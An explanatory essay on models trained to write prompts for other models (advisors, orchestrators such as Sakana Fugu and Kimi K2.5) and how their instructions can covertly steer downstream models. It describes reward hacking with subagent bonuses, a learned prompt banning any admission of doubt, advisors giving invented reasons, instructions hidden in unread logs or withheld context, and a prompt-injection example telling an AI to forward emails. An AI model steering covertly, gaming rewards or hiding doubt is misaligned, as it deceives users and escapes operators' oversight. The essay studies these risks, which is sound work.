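# Models that write prompts for other models, and the risk of hidden steering

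## Models trained to write prompts for other models

A large language model takes in text, called the prompt, and produces text in reply. A small change in the prompt's wording can change the reply a good deal. Most applications also place a system prompt before the user's text. The company that runs the application writes the system prompt, which contains standing instructions about tone, format and what to refuse. Users normally don't see it.

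A model's response to a prompt depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The companies behind the strongest models mostly keep those weights private and sell access over the internet. A customer who wants such a model to do better at tax returns, for example, usually cannot retrain it and can only change the prompt. For years people rewrote prompts by hand, trying one wording after another.

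Developers increasingly train one model to write prompts for another. A *prompt intermediary* is a trained model whose output goes to another model as its prompt, as advice or as a subtask. The *downstream model* receives this text, and its weights stay fixed. This can work very well, but it also puts a new source of instructions between users and the model that answers them. The usual training method rewards the intermediary for what the downstream model does, almost regardless of what the instructions were. The intermediary might therefore learn to steer the downstream model in ways that neither users nor operators (the people who run the system) would notice. Both the likelihood of such steering and the ways to check for it depend on the details of how these systems learn.

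*RLPrompt* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2022) used reward alone to train a small network to write prompts for a frozen model. The prompts were two or five tokens (words or pieces of words) long and were often gibberish. *PRewrite* (Kong, Amba Hombaiah and colleagues, 2024) used a full language model to write the prompts. The resulting instructions were readable and raised a frozen model's accuracy on a set of school maths problems from 29.9% to 53.6%.

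### Kinds of intermediary

Intermediaries differ in how often they write and for how many models. Some write a *reusable prompt*, a single text used for every query in a task. Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar (2026) trained such a model in *RLPE* (Reinforcement Learned Prompt Engineering). Once the prompt is written, the operator can switch the writer off, and can read the prompt before it affects any user.

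A *per-query intermediary* writes fresh text for each query, so it has to run for as long as the system does and nobody can read its output in advance. The "advisor models" that Asawa, Zhu and colleagues describe in *How to Train Your Advisor* (2026) are an example. An *orchestrator* is a per-query intermediary that directs several downstream models by splitting a task into pieces and writing an instruction for each piece. In *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (2025), Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues at the Japanese company Sakana AI trained a small orchestrator to direct much larger models, including GPT-5.

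A *prompt optimizer* does a similar job without training any model. It is a search procedure that uses an ordinary language model to repeatedly revise a prompt in response to scores. Two prompt optimizers serve as the standard comparison for trained intermediaries, and they show how much revision can achieve without training.

*TextGrad* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) presents a method modelled on ordinary neural-network training, where a gradient is a set of numbers indicating how to adjust each weight to reduce the error. The method uses written criticism instead of numbers. One call to a language model answers a question using the current prompt, and another evaluates the answer. Further calls turn the evaluation into criticism, first of the answer and then of the prompt that led to it. A last call rewrites the prompt to address the criticism. On one reasoning task, this raised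 accuracy from 77.8% to 91.9%. The starting prompt had asked for little more than step-by-step thinking, while the revised one told the model to list each item with its quantity, add up the list and double-check the count.

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that keeps a pool of candidate prompts. Each round, it picks a candidate and runs the system with it on a small batch of questions. A language model then receives the prompt, the full record of the run, the scores and any written feedback, such as a compiler's error message. It diagnoses what went wrong and proposes a revision, which joins the pool only if it scores better on the same batch. GEPA chooses the next prompt to revise from those that do best on at least some questions, rather than always taking the one with the best average, which keeps different approaches in use. In one published example, a one-line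 seed prompt grew into a page of instructions on how to search for the document that the first search had missed.

Agrawal and colleagues report that their prompt optimizer, GEPA, outperformed a standard form of reinforcement learning that changed the answering model's own weights. Its average lead was 6% across six tasks, with up to 35 times fewer trial runs. For finding hidden steering, the important difference between prompt optimizers and trained intermediaries is where the learning is stored. Everything learned about the downstream model during a GEPA run is in the finished prompt, where a person can read it. A trained intermediary stores what it has learned in its weights, and a reader sees only the texts it writes.

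### One step of training

In reinforcement learning, a model tries different outputs and is trained on the scores they receive. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) describes the usual setup for language models, in which the model in training is the agent and the environment is whatever evaluates its output, most often another model that imitates human judgements. When the agent is an intermediary, the environment also includes the downstream model. The environment takes in the intermediary's text and returns a score, and everything the downstream model does with the text happens between those two steps.

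Suppose the task is a tax return. The intermediary reads the return and produces eight pieces of advice, which differ because a language model picks each token partly at random. The downstream model then works out the tax eight times, once with each piece of advice. A program scores each result 1 if it matches the correct figure and 0 otherwise. Training then updates the intermediary's weights so that the advice that led to above-average scores becomes more likely and the other advice less likely.

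The rule for that last step is usually Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training a model on mathematics problems. Earlier methods trained an additional large model to predict how much reward to expect, so that a result could count as better or worse than expected. GRPO drops that model and uses the average score of the group. If $G$ texts earn rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of text $i$ is

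$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the group's mean score and $s$ is its standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. If two of the eight tax attempts succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each of the two successful pieces of advice then has an advantage of about +1.7, and each of the six others about −0.6. The update raises or lowers the probability of every token in a text according to that text's advantage, with a cap on how much credit a single update can gain by moving any one probability.

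Training compares each text's score with the others in its group, so the prompt-writing model learns nothing when all the scores are the same. *Decoupled Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026) met this problem on a travel-planning benchmark where the downstream models almost never produced a passing plan, and switched to a finer-grained reward for training. To avoid the same problem, Singhal and colleagues ran good and bad prompts over the training data and kept only the questions that the downstream model answered correctly more often with the good prompts, which removed up to half the data on some benchmarks. This filtering is sensible, but it means that their intermediary trained only on questions where the prompt affected the downstream model's behaviour.

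The whole procedure aims at one quantity:

$$\max_{\theta}\; J(\theta), \qquad J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\,x \sim \mathcal{D},\; a \sim \pi_\theta(a \mid x),\; y \sim M(y \mid x, a)}\big[R(x, y)\big]$$

Here $x$ is a query from the training collection $\mathcal{D}$, and $\theta$ is the intermediary's weights, the only part that training can change. $\pi_\theta(a \mid x)$ is the probability that the intermediary, given $x$, writes the advice $a$. $M(y \mid x, a)$ is the probability that the downstream model, given the query and the advice, answers $y$. $R(x, y)$ is the score of that answer, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the random choices of $x$, $a$ and $y$. When the intermediary writes reusable prompts, $x$ is instead a batch of examples from the task, and the score is an average over many answers.

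The advice $a$ does not appear in $R$, so training does not score the text directly. It ranks texts only by $q(x,a)$, the average reward the downstream model earns on query $x$ after receiving advice $a$. A clear explanation, a misleading one and a string of nonsense therefore rank equally if the downstream model answers equally well after reading them.

The mathematics of the update makes the same point from another side. The direction in which to change $\theta$ is

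$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid x)\big]$$

The downstream model $M$ drops out of the derivative because it does not depend on $\theta$. It affects training only through its replies, so the method works even on models behind a paid interface. Anything the intermediary encodes about $M$ also comes from those replies, and this can include quirks that $M$'s makers do not know about.

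Most systems also check the format of the text. In RLPE, output that does not follow the required layout earns −0.1, and the downstream model never runs. Such checks stop mattering early, because once every text in a group has the right layout, only the downstream answers separate them.

### Advice for each query

Asawa and colleagues built the simplest version of a per-query intermediary and some variations. In the two-step design, the advisor reads the query and writes advice, and the downstream model reads both and answers. In the three-step design, the downstream model makes a first attempt, the advisor comments on it, and the downstream model revises. For long tasks, the advisor gives advice at intervals. When they let the downstream model choose when to request advice, strong models rarely did. The advisors' influence therefore depends on a system that inserts their advice whether or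 not the downstream model requests it.

The main experiments paired small open models from the Qwen family, as advisors, with inexpensive commercial models. The tax task used the three-step design and GPT-4.1 mini. In the translation task, GPT-4o mini translated Kalamang, a language with very few written sources, into English. The score was chrF, which measures how closely the characters of a translation match a reference. In the software task, Gemini 2.5 Flash fixed problems in a code library and received new advice after every five actions.

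| Task and measure | Downstream model alone | With untrained advisor | With trained advisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax returns, accuracy | 64.8% | 52.0% | 76.8% |
| Kalamang to English, chrF | 33.1 | 33.2 | 45.8 |
| Software, problems resolved | 61.2% | 52.6% | 61.2% |
| Software, average steps taken | 19.1 | 13.7 | 14.4 |

GEPA, given equal access to the reward, reached 58.4% on the tax task and 33.0 on translation, so it did not beat the unadvised model on either. The saving in software steps is 24.6%. (The paper's abstract attributes that percentage to the stronger Gemini 3 Pro, but the detailed results show it for Gemini 2.5 Flash.)

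The tax results suggest that a model may follow advice even when the advice makes its answers worse. GPT-4.1 mini could do nearly two thirds of the returns unaided. Asawa and colleagues had it attempt each return before seeing any advice, partly to guard against harmful advice, but advice from an untrained model still lowered its score by almost 13 points. The test set held only 25 returns, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain. Bad advice does not always lower performance, though. The untrained advisor made no difference to translation, and advisors trained for one task did not lower GPT-4o mini's accuracy on an unrelated set of maths problems.

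Another of their comparisons roughly measures how much control text alone can provide. The researchers used Qwen2.5 7B, an open downstream model whose weights they could change. Training it directly on translation raised its score from 31.2 to 42.4. Leaving its weights unchanged and training a smaller advisor for it raised the score to 39.0, achieving about 70% of the gain from direct training. A trained advisor made no significant difference on general mathematics, where the downstream model was already performing near its limit.

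The reward also changed how the advice was written in the software experiment. It was 0 for an unresolved problem and between 0.5 and 1 for a resolved one, with more for fewer steps. Before training, a typical piece of advice was a four-part plan with sample code. After training, the advice for the same problem was to inspect one property, and it included the search command for finding it. Here the reward seems to have favoured text that a human colleague would also find more useful.

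The experiments on personal preferences bear more directly on hidden steering, because there the advisor learned something that no one had told it. The task was to write reviews of books and films for five named users, each of whom had a preferred length that appeared in neither model's instructions. The reward was

$$R = \frac{1}{1 + |L - P|/P}$$

where $L$ is the length of the review and $P$ the preferred length. For a user who wants 10 words, a 500-word review earns 0.02 and a 9-word review 0.91. The advisor received only these numbers. By the end of training the average reward was 0.94, while GEPA and a method that builds a written profile of each user barely improved on no optimization at all. The trained advisor even did better than a fixed prompt that listed everyone's true preferences.

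In this experiment, the advisor's own instructions told it to think about length. When Asawa and colleagues removed that hint and repeated the training, the advisor reached the same score but needed 20 passes through the data instead of 5.

In the published advice for one user, Matei, who wanted ten-word reviews, the advisor wrote before training that he liked detailed analysis and recommended 500 to 600 words. After training, it wrote that he preferred concise reviews and recommended 8 to 10. Training corrected the number because the score depended on it. The reward never checked the stated reason, which was invented in the first case and fits the facts in the second. Anyone who treats an advisor's stated reasons as an account of what it has learned is therefore relying on something the training did not test.

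### Prompts written once

RLPE trains its writer to look at where a model goes wrong and write instructions to fix it, as a human prompt engineer does. The writer is a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters, and the downstream model is gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The writer receives ten traces, each containing a question, the downstream model's private reasoning, its final reply, whether that reply was marked correct, and the correct answer. It then writes one prompt, and its reward is the downstream model's accuracy when it answers the same ten questions with that prompt.

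Training took 50 steps, each with 32 groups of eight prompts, for a total of 12,800 rollouts (complete trials from prompt to score). A run finished in 9 to 14 hours on five graphics processors. That is little computing by the standards of the field, and a small company could afford it.

On Enigmata, a collection of logic puzzles, the trained writer's prompts raised the downstream model's average accuracy from about 0.35, with no special prompt, to 0.516. Prompts by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave 0.448 and prompts by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 gave 0.414, although both models are far larger than the writer and received the same instructions and traces. The writer also led on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems, with 0.275 against 0.230 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On block-stacking plans, it fell well behind Claude Opus 5 (0.466 against 0.581) and also lost to GEPA and TextGrad. Singhal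 and colleagues trained a separate writer for each benchmark. A small model trained with a narrow reward can still find prompts that stronger general models miss, but it is unclear from the scores why those prompts work better.

One prompt from a training run on the reasoning problems is public. It calls the downstream model an "Advanced Reasoning Engine" and tells it to trace every step, check its result before answering and finish with a line in a fixed form. A human engineer could have written much of this, but the first rule is odder because it forbids any expression of uncertainty, including words such as "probably", "likely" and "maybe". The prompt also tells the model, near the end, to "Assume every problem is solvable."

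That rule makes sense given the score. The grader checks the final answer and gives no credit for an honest admission of doubt, so if banning doubt stops the downstream model from giving up early, accuracy goes up. But hedges help users judge when to trust an answer, and the reward doesn't account for that loss. An operator who reads the prompt will see the ban at once, while a user who sees only confident answers has no way to know that an instruction is responsible for the confidence.

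### Instructions for several models at once

An orchestrator can control more than the wording of prompts. The Conductor, which has 7 billion parameters, reads a problem and writes a plan of up to five steps as three lists. The first list describes the subtasks in ordinary language, the second names the worker (downstream model) for each subtask, and the third, an access list, sets which earlier subtasks and answers each worker can read. In the published example, the problem is to count certain sections of an array of numbers. The Conductor assigns one worker to design an efficient algorithm and a second to implement it in Python, with access to the first worker's answer.

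Nielsen and colleagues trained it on 960 problems in mathematics, coding and general reasoning. A plan earns 0 if a program cannot parse it, 0.5 if it is well-formed but its final answer is wrong, and 1 if its final answer is right. They sampled 64 plans for each question, compared with eight in RLPE. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on this family of methods, explains that GRPO often uses large groups because a text's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the others written for the same question.

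GRPO subtracts the group's mean score and divides by the group's spread, so when every plan in a group parses, scores of 0.5 and 1 produce the same advantages as scores of 0 and 1. The 0.5 therefore does not reward good planning. Once every plan parses, the advantages depend only on the final answer, as they do for a single advisor.

With all models at their full reasoning budgets, the Conductor averaged 77.3 over seven benchmarks, against 74.8 for GPT-5, the best of its workers. Early in training, its plans only gave reasonable subtasks. Later plans also used planners, had workers share their reasoning and added steps to verify the result, though the reward specified none of these strategies.

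Nielsen and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-parameter version, which learned to pick the same workers in the same proportions as the larger model but scored lower on coding. They compared the subtasks the two versions wrote and attributed the gap to the larger model's better-written instructions. If they are right, wording measurably affects performance even when the choice of workers is the same, though differences in the access lists could explain part of the gap.

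Access lists let an orchestrator steer a worker by withholding earlier answers. The worker cannot object to an answer it never receives, and someone who reads only that worker's instruction would find nothing wrong. Later designs give the orchestrator more control. In *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026), the orchestrator sets each new worker's goal, context, tools and budget.

The approach is spreading quickly. *Decoupled Multi-Agent Orchestration* already uses the Conductor as a baseline, retrained for a new set of six workers, and Sakana AI's Fugu and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 have taken trained orchestration beyond research papers. Some versions do score the text to some extent. *E$^3$-Orch* (2026), like the Conductor, updates only the orchestrator and treats the frozen workers as part of the environment, but its reward also counts the cost of a run and whether the plan is complete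 and executable. The plan check covers only structure, so it would not catch a well-formed plan with a misleading instruction in it. *DynaFlow* (2026) uses no reward. Its orchestrator learns to imitate a teacher model's plans, after a filter has removed those that led to wrong answers or broke the rules for delegation. Imitation gives a model less room to discover new ways of influencing its workers, though the model would presumably copy any that the teacher used.

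### Training without a KL penalty

There is a standard way to keep a model's writing from wandering during reinforcement learning. It is the KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The trainer keeps a copy of the model as it was at the start, called the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and subtracts a penalty from the objective:

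$$J(\theta) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid x)}\right]$$

The penalty grows when the model favours texts the reference model would rarely write, and $\beta$ sets the penalty's weight. *DeepSeekMath* describes the penalty as the standard guard against over-optimizing a reward model, which means exploiting its errors to raise the score. The paper used $\beta = 0.04$. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* counts the penalty as part of the standard implementation of GRPO.

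RLPE set the penalty to zero, and the Conductor trained without it. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), on mathematical reasoning with tools, also leaves it out. When the model in training solves problems itself and a program checks the answers, there is no error-prone reward model to exploit, and the penalty mostly slows learning down. An intermediary is different because another language model turns its text into the answer that gets checked, and that model may respond to text in ways no one intended.

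A short calculation shows what the zero permits. With the penalty in place, the best possible intermediary writes advice $a$ with a probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(q(x,a)/\beta\big)$$

The first factor is how likely the original model was to write the text, and the second is how well the text works. If $\beta = 0.05$, for example (real implementations scale the term differently), a text that the original model was a million times less likely to write than some ordinary alternative needs about 0.69 more reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, to become equally likely. With $\beta = 0$, the first factor no longer counts, and any advantage in reward, however small, makes the strange text the better choice if training ever comes across it.

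There is little evidence so far on how much real intermediaries use this freedom. Kong and colleagues trained their rewriter with the penalty and always got readable prompts. They credit both the penalty and the use of a capable language model as the writer, but did not separate the effects of the two. The public RLPE prompt is perfectly readable without any penalty, which suggests that starting with a capable model does much to keep prompts readable, at least over 50 steps of training. But it is a single hand-picked example. GRPO's cap on each update does not guarantee readable prompts either, because it limits how fast the writer drifts from its starting point but not how far.

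Restoring the penalty would not remove every worry about an intermediary either. The penalty is for text that the original model was unlikely to write, so it falls most heavily on gibberish. It may be close to zero for a fluent instruction that misleads the downstream model or forbids it from admitting doubt, because the original model could easily have written one.

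## What it means for the steering to be hidden

An intermediary is useful only if it changes the downstream model's behaviour, so steering by itself is no cause for concern. Asawa and colleagues, for example, trained advisor models that steered another model towards correct tax returns. Steering is *hidden* when it changes the downstream model's behaviour in a way that the people responsible for the system have not approved and would not discover from what they normally see.

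Steering is hidden only if both conditions hold. A company that keeps its prompts secret from competitors is practising ordinary commercial secrecy if its own staff know exactly what the prompts do. An operator might not approve of the ban in Singhal and colleagues' prompt on expressing doubt, but the ban is plainly visible. The word "normally" matters because an investigator with full access and several weeks could uncover a great deal, whereas an operator usually sees final answers, average scores, bills and perhaps a few logs.

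An operator who trains an intermediary for accuracy has approved of higher accuracy, but not of every way of raising it. Otherwise, nothing the intermediary learned from the reward could count as unapproved. If the intermediary's prompts make the downstream model stop admitting doubt, the operator has approved of that change only if they know about it, at least roughly, and accept it. Nobody reviews every habit of a model, so for changes too small for anyone to have considered, a fair test is whether the operator would object on finding out.

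Steering can count as hidden even if nobody intended it. It can also be hidden from some people but not others, because the staff who run a system see more of it than its users do, and when a system spans several companies, each company sees a different part.

### Four cases

Sometimes the people responsible never see the prompt. Suppose a shop rents a sales assistant from a supplier, and the supplier's intermediary model has learned to tell the downstream model to leave out products that take long to explain. The shop's staff see sensible recommendations and have no way to know that an instruction is excluding half the catalogue.

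Keeping a log helps only if someone reads it. A tax service that handles 10,000 returns a day would log 10,000 pieces of advice every day. Reading them at a minute each would take 167 hours, which is full-time work for about 21 people. For months, the advisor could instruct the downstream model to skip a rarely used deduction without anyone noticing, even though the instruction was in the log.

In other cases someone does read the text but cannot tell what it is for. For example, telling a travel assistant to "Compare flights by departure time first" sends most customers to one airline if that airline runs nearly all the morning flights. The instruction looks reasonable, so a reader would notice the effect only by knowing the timetable or comparing bookings made with and without the instruction. An orchestrator that withholds an earlier answer from a worker is another such case.

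The hardest case is text whose effect does not come from its meaning. The *plain meaning* of a prompt is what a competent reader would say it asks for. Two prompts can share a plain meaning and still produce different behaviour, because a language model responds to the exact words. Suppose an intermediary chooses "kindly review this contract" over "please review this contract", and the downstream model flags fewer risky clauses after "kindly". A lawyer could read the prompt carefully and find nothing wrong with it. A prompt's *residual effect* is the part of its effect that disappears when someone rewords it without changing its plain meaning. The gibberish prompts that Deng and colleagues found must have worked largely through residual effects, since they had little plain meaning. Readers could at least see that those prompts were strange, but a fluent prompt can have a residual effect without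 looking unusual.

Publishing the text and paying people to read it would solve the problem for the shop and the tax service. It might not help the travel company, and it would not help the lawyer.

Making the text visible can be quite simple. In 2023 OpenAI put a language model in front of its image generator, DALL-E 3, to expand a user's short request into a detailed description. OpenAI did this partly to get better pictures and partly for safety, for example to remove the names of public figures. Someone who asked for a picture of a doctor could therefore get one whose details came mostly from the language model. But developers who used DALL-E 3 through OpenAI's programming interface received the rewritten prompt along with the image. They could not switch off the rewriting, but they could compare the rewritten prompt with their own, so heavy steering was not hidden from them.

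### Sakana Fugu

Sakana AI launched Fugu in June 2026. A customer sends a request to one address and gets one answer, as with any other model, though several models may have worked on it. Sakana AI promises in its launch announcement, *Sakana Fugu*, that the complexity of such a system "never reaches your code".

The *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (Fugu Team, 2026) describes two versions of Fugu. In the basic version, a small trained component reads the request and picks one model to handle it. It writes no instructions, so it is not a prompt intermediary in the sense used here. It can still steer by its choice of model, and on some programming tasks it switched back and forth between GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

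The Ultra version is fully a prompt intermediary. It builds on the Conductor and writes the same kind of plan for each request. Sakana trained it in much the same way, again without a KL penalty. In June the worker models included Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so Sakana's model was writing instructions for three competitors' models.

In one published example, Ultra gave GPT-5.5 the job of setting up a server for distributing software packages. GPT-5.5 built the server and checked that it was reachable. Ultra then had Claude Opus 4.8 list the concrete risks in GPT-5.5's work. Opus found that the check had reached a leftover process instead of the intended server, and GPT-5.5 used these findings to finish the job. Any customer would presumably approve of steering like this. It also seems to help more generally. On SWE-Bench Pro, a collection of software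 engineering tasks, Ultra scored 73.7, while Opus 4.8, the best of the three workers, scored 69.2.

Ultra also uses the access list to control which other workers' actions and answers a worker can see within a plan. Workers do share a record of tool use from earlier turns of the conversation. Sakana's engineers added this isolation within plans because, without it, the first worker to act set the direction for all the rest. That is a good reason, but the isolation may also leave a worker without the context it needs to notice that a plan is misleading.

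Customers cannot fill that gap. Sakana AI's product page, *Sakana Fugu*, states that information about which models handled a request "is not exposed by design". The company's developer documentation, *Models*, lists a field in each Ultra reply for the number of tokens used in orchestration, which the customer pays for, but no field for their text. Reasoning summaries may be a partial exception. A configuration file in the company's *Get Started* marks Ultra as able to supply them, with the default set to none, but it is unclear whether they would include the instructions to the workers.

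The table shows what each party can see when a request goes through Ultra.

| Party | Original request | Which models ran | Instructions to the models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User of an app built on Ultra | Their own words | No | No | Whatever the app displays |
| Customer who built the app | Yes | No | No, only a token count | Final answer and any tool calls |
| Sakana | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it records or inspects them | Yes |
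| Provider of a downstream model | Only what reaches its model | Only that its own model ran | Those sent to its own model | Its own model's reply |

The last row is an inference from Ultra's design and applies to closed models, which run on their makers' servers. Sakana AI's privacy policy (2026) lists infrastructure providers among those who may receive customers' data, but names no model company. In another example from the technical report, a benchmark task about breaking a cipher, Ultra had Claude Opus 4.8 build an attack and then assigned GPT-5.5 to derive the mathematics again from first principles. Anthropic and OpenAI would each have received only their own model's share of the work and whatever else the access list passed to that model.

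The customer, Sakana and the provider can therefore each miss the same instruction for a different reason. The customer never sees it. Sakana could look at it, but would have to find it among a very large number of others. The provider receives the text but not the plan that would explain its purpose. If the instruction works through its residual effect, none of them would learn much by reading it.

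It is also unclear who is responsible. Sakana AI (2026) states in its terms of service that it does not control the third parties whose services it uses, and it disclaims responsibility for the resulting output. The terms make customers responsible for checking the output's accuracy. They also forbid customers to reverse-engineer the service or probe it for vulnerabilities, which might well rule out the experiments a worried customer would want to run.

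Approval given once may not last, either. When another company releases a new frontier model, Sakana AI expects to spend about two weeks training and evaluating updated versions of Fugu before it offers them. Customers can request a numbered version of Ultra instead of the newest, which should protect them from some of these changes. The current version, 2.0, uses what Sakana calls open and specialised models. Anyone can run an open model on their own servers, so its developer might not receive even the part of the instructions that a provider would otherwise see. According to Sakana AI's *Pricing*, the charge for basic Fugu currently depends on the underlying model, which gives customers a rough hint about what ran, but from 5 January 2027 it will be the same whichever model answers.

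Outsiders have had more success inspecting the research behind Fugu. *Trinity*, the basic version's predecessor, came with a downloadable copy of its trained component. *How Fugu Is Implemented*, a technical blog post, reports a reconstruction that picked the expected model and role in 35 of 37 test cases. Outsiders can't inspect the commercial system this way because Sakana's public code only installs a connection to it.

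Every commercial model has hidden workings, and nobody can read the reasons for an answer from a model's weights. But Ultra's instructions are ordinary sentences, which Sakana could show to customers. Sakana has told customers openly that it keeps the routing secret, and nothing described here suggests that Ultra steers against their interests. Still, an assurance from Anthropic or OpenAI about how its model behaves does not cover the instructions that another company's model adds.

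### Kimi K2.5

Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, can act as an orchestrator that splits a task among subagents working in parallel, in a setup Moonshot calls an agent swarm. The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) explains that reinforcement learning updated only the orchestrator. The subagents were frozen copies of the same model from earlier points in its training. When a task fails, it is hard to tell whether the orchestrator's plan or a subagent's work was at fault, and training both at once would have made this harder.

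Moonshot has released the model's weights, so an operator who runs the swarm on its own machines can record every instruction the orchestrator sends to a subagent, which no customer can do with Fugu. But Kimi's announcement gives limits of 100 subagents and 1,500 tool calls per task, so a single request could produce more text than anyone would want to read.

The training also produced a clear example of an orchestrator being drawn towards behaviour that nobody wanted. The reward had three parts:

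$$r = \lambda_1\, r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2\, r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}$$

Here $r_{\text{perf}}$ scores the final result, $r_{\text{parallel}}$ rewards the orchestrator for starting subagents, and $r_{\text{finish}}$ rewards it for subtasks that the subagents complete. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the size of the two bonuses. Moonshot added the bonus for starting subagents because orchestrators tend to do all the work alone. But an orchestrator can also get that bonus by starting many subagents without dividing the work usefully. This is *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task as intended. The bonus for completed subtasks is meant to prevent this.

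That fix has a weakness, because trivial subtasks are the easiest to complete. Moonshot therefore also gradually reduced both bonuses to zero during training, so that by the end only the result counted.

A habit of starting needless subagents might still survive, because it adds little to the time counted for a task. Moonshot limits that time by counting *critical steps*, which are the orchestrator's steps plus those of the slowest subagent in each parallel group. If the orchestrator takes one step and starts three subagents that need 10, 12 and 40 steps, the total is 41, not 63. The two quicker subagents add nothing to the count, whether or not they do anything useful. Someone who tracked the number of subagents alongside the quality of the results could spot the problem, but a user waiting for a finished report could not.

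On tasks that involve searching widely for information, the swarm raised a combined measure of accuracy and completeness from 72.8% with a single agent to 79.0%, and it finished up to 4.5 times as fast.

### Where unwanted steering could come from

Unwanted steering has four possible sources. One is the intermediary's maker, whose interests may differ from its customers'. Ultra's customers pay a fixed rate per token whichever models do the work, so Sakana presumably keeps more of the fee when cheaper models do it. Sakana also charges for orchestration tokens. It could therefore make more money from an orchestrator that favoured cheap workers or long plans. This ordinary business incentive is not evidence that Sakana acts on it, but customers have no direct way to check.

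An outsider might also corrupt the intermediary, for example by tampering with its training data or with the text it reads while working. Sakana AI may train its models on what customers submit unless they opt out, so an attacker could try to influence later versions by using the service. Whether this would work depends on how carefully Sakana filters the data.

The reward can also teach unwanted steering without anyone meaning harm. Moonshot wanted useful parallel work, but its first bonus would have rewarded useless parallel work too. The ban on doubt in Singhal and colleagues' prompt seems to have arisen in a similar way.

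The most speculative possibility is that the intermediary has goals of its own, meaning it pushes towards some outcome across many tasks even when this earns no reward. From outside, such a goal could look much like a habit learned from reward. If its prompts stayed slanted even when the slant lowered its score, that would suggest a goal, though habits can also persist after the rewards that produced them stop.

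The wording of an instruction will rarely show where it came from. The travel assistant's advice to compare departure times first could come from a supplier that has a deal with the airline, an attacker who altered the training data, a reward for quick bookings, or a preference the intermediary had somehow acquired. Each cause needs a different fix. Retraining on clean data would remove the attacker's influence, for example, but the same advice would probably come back if the reward for quick bookings had caused it.

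Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a trained intermediary has ever covertly steered a model in a deployed product. Moonshot's case is not an example, because it concerns a flaw in a training reward that the company's own engineers identified and designed against. An absence of public reports would not be very reassuring either, because Fugu's customers do not see the instructions and may not probe the system, which makes it hard for them to report an incident. The best evidence would be in Sakana's own records.

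## Instructions inserted by the intermediary or by someone who corrupts it

*Covert instruction injection* is hidden steering through an explicit instruction in the intermediary's text. It is the simplest way for an intermediary to steer a downstream model. Suppose a camera shop's assistant relies on an advisor model, and the advisor inserts a line favouring one brand into otherwise sensible advice. The assistant will probably follow that line, because its job is to follow the advisor. The line's meaning is plain, so an employee who came across it and knew the shop's wishes could object at once.

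Security researchers have long studied a related problem called *prompt injection*, in which a model treats text from an unauthorised source as an instruction. A typical case is a web page with a line telling any AI system that reads it to forward the user's emails. A model that complies has made a mistake, because a web page has no authority over it. A model that follows its intermediary's covert instruction has not made that mistake, because the instruction, though unauthorised, comes from an authorised source. The operator installed the intermediary to write instructions, and the operator's software delivers its text where the operator's own instructions normally go.

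Jailbreaking also differs in what the model is asked to do. A user who jailbreaks a model tries to persuade it to break its maker's rules, usually to get something they forbid, whereas a covert instruction may ask only for things the rules allow. For example, it may tell a shop's model to promote a brand, which shops do all the time and a good shop assistant should be willing to do.

Legitimate delegation is hard to tell apart from covert injection because the downstream model may see no difference between them. When Sakana's Ultra told Claude Opus 4.8 to list the risks in GPT-5.5's work, the instruction took the same route a harmful one would have. The difference is whether the operator would approve, and the downstream model can't tell that from the text.

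### How a model decides whom to obey

AI companies train their models to rank instructions by source. Without a ranking, any customer could cancel a shop's rules by telling the assistant to ignore them. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents the ranking as a way to settle conflicts between instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI (2025) set out these ranks in the October 2025 version:

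| Rank | Source of the instruction |
|---|---|
| Root | Fixed rules in the Spec, which no message can override |
| System | OpenAI, through the Spec or through messages it adds |
| Developer | The company that builds the application |
| User | The person using the application |
| Guideline | Defaults in the Spec that context alone can override |
| No authority | Models' own replies, tool output, quoted text, images and attached files |

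(A company's system prompt, confusingly, counts as a developer message in this scheme.)

The model first collects every instruction that might apply, including all unquoted text in system, developer and user messages. Each instruction takes the rank of the message that contains it. The model then discards instructions that conflict with a higher-ranking one, that a later message of the same rank replaces, or that look like mistakes. It should follow the rest.

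The weak point is that the application, not the model, labels each message and so sets its rank. A developer can send any sequence of developer, user and assistant messages, including "assistant" replies that the assistant never wrote. An intermediary model's text would have no authority if it were labelled as an assistant message. But the operator wants the downstream model to act on the text, so the software pastes it into a developer or user message, where it takes on that message's rank. If a customer's request and the intermediary's text both arrive as user messages, with the intermediary's text second, that text takes precedence wherever the two conflict.

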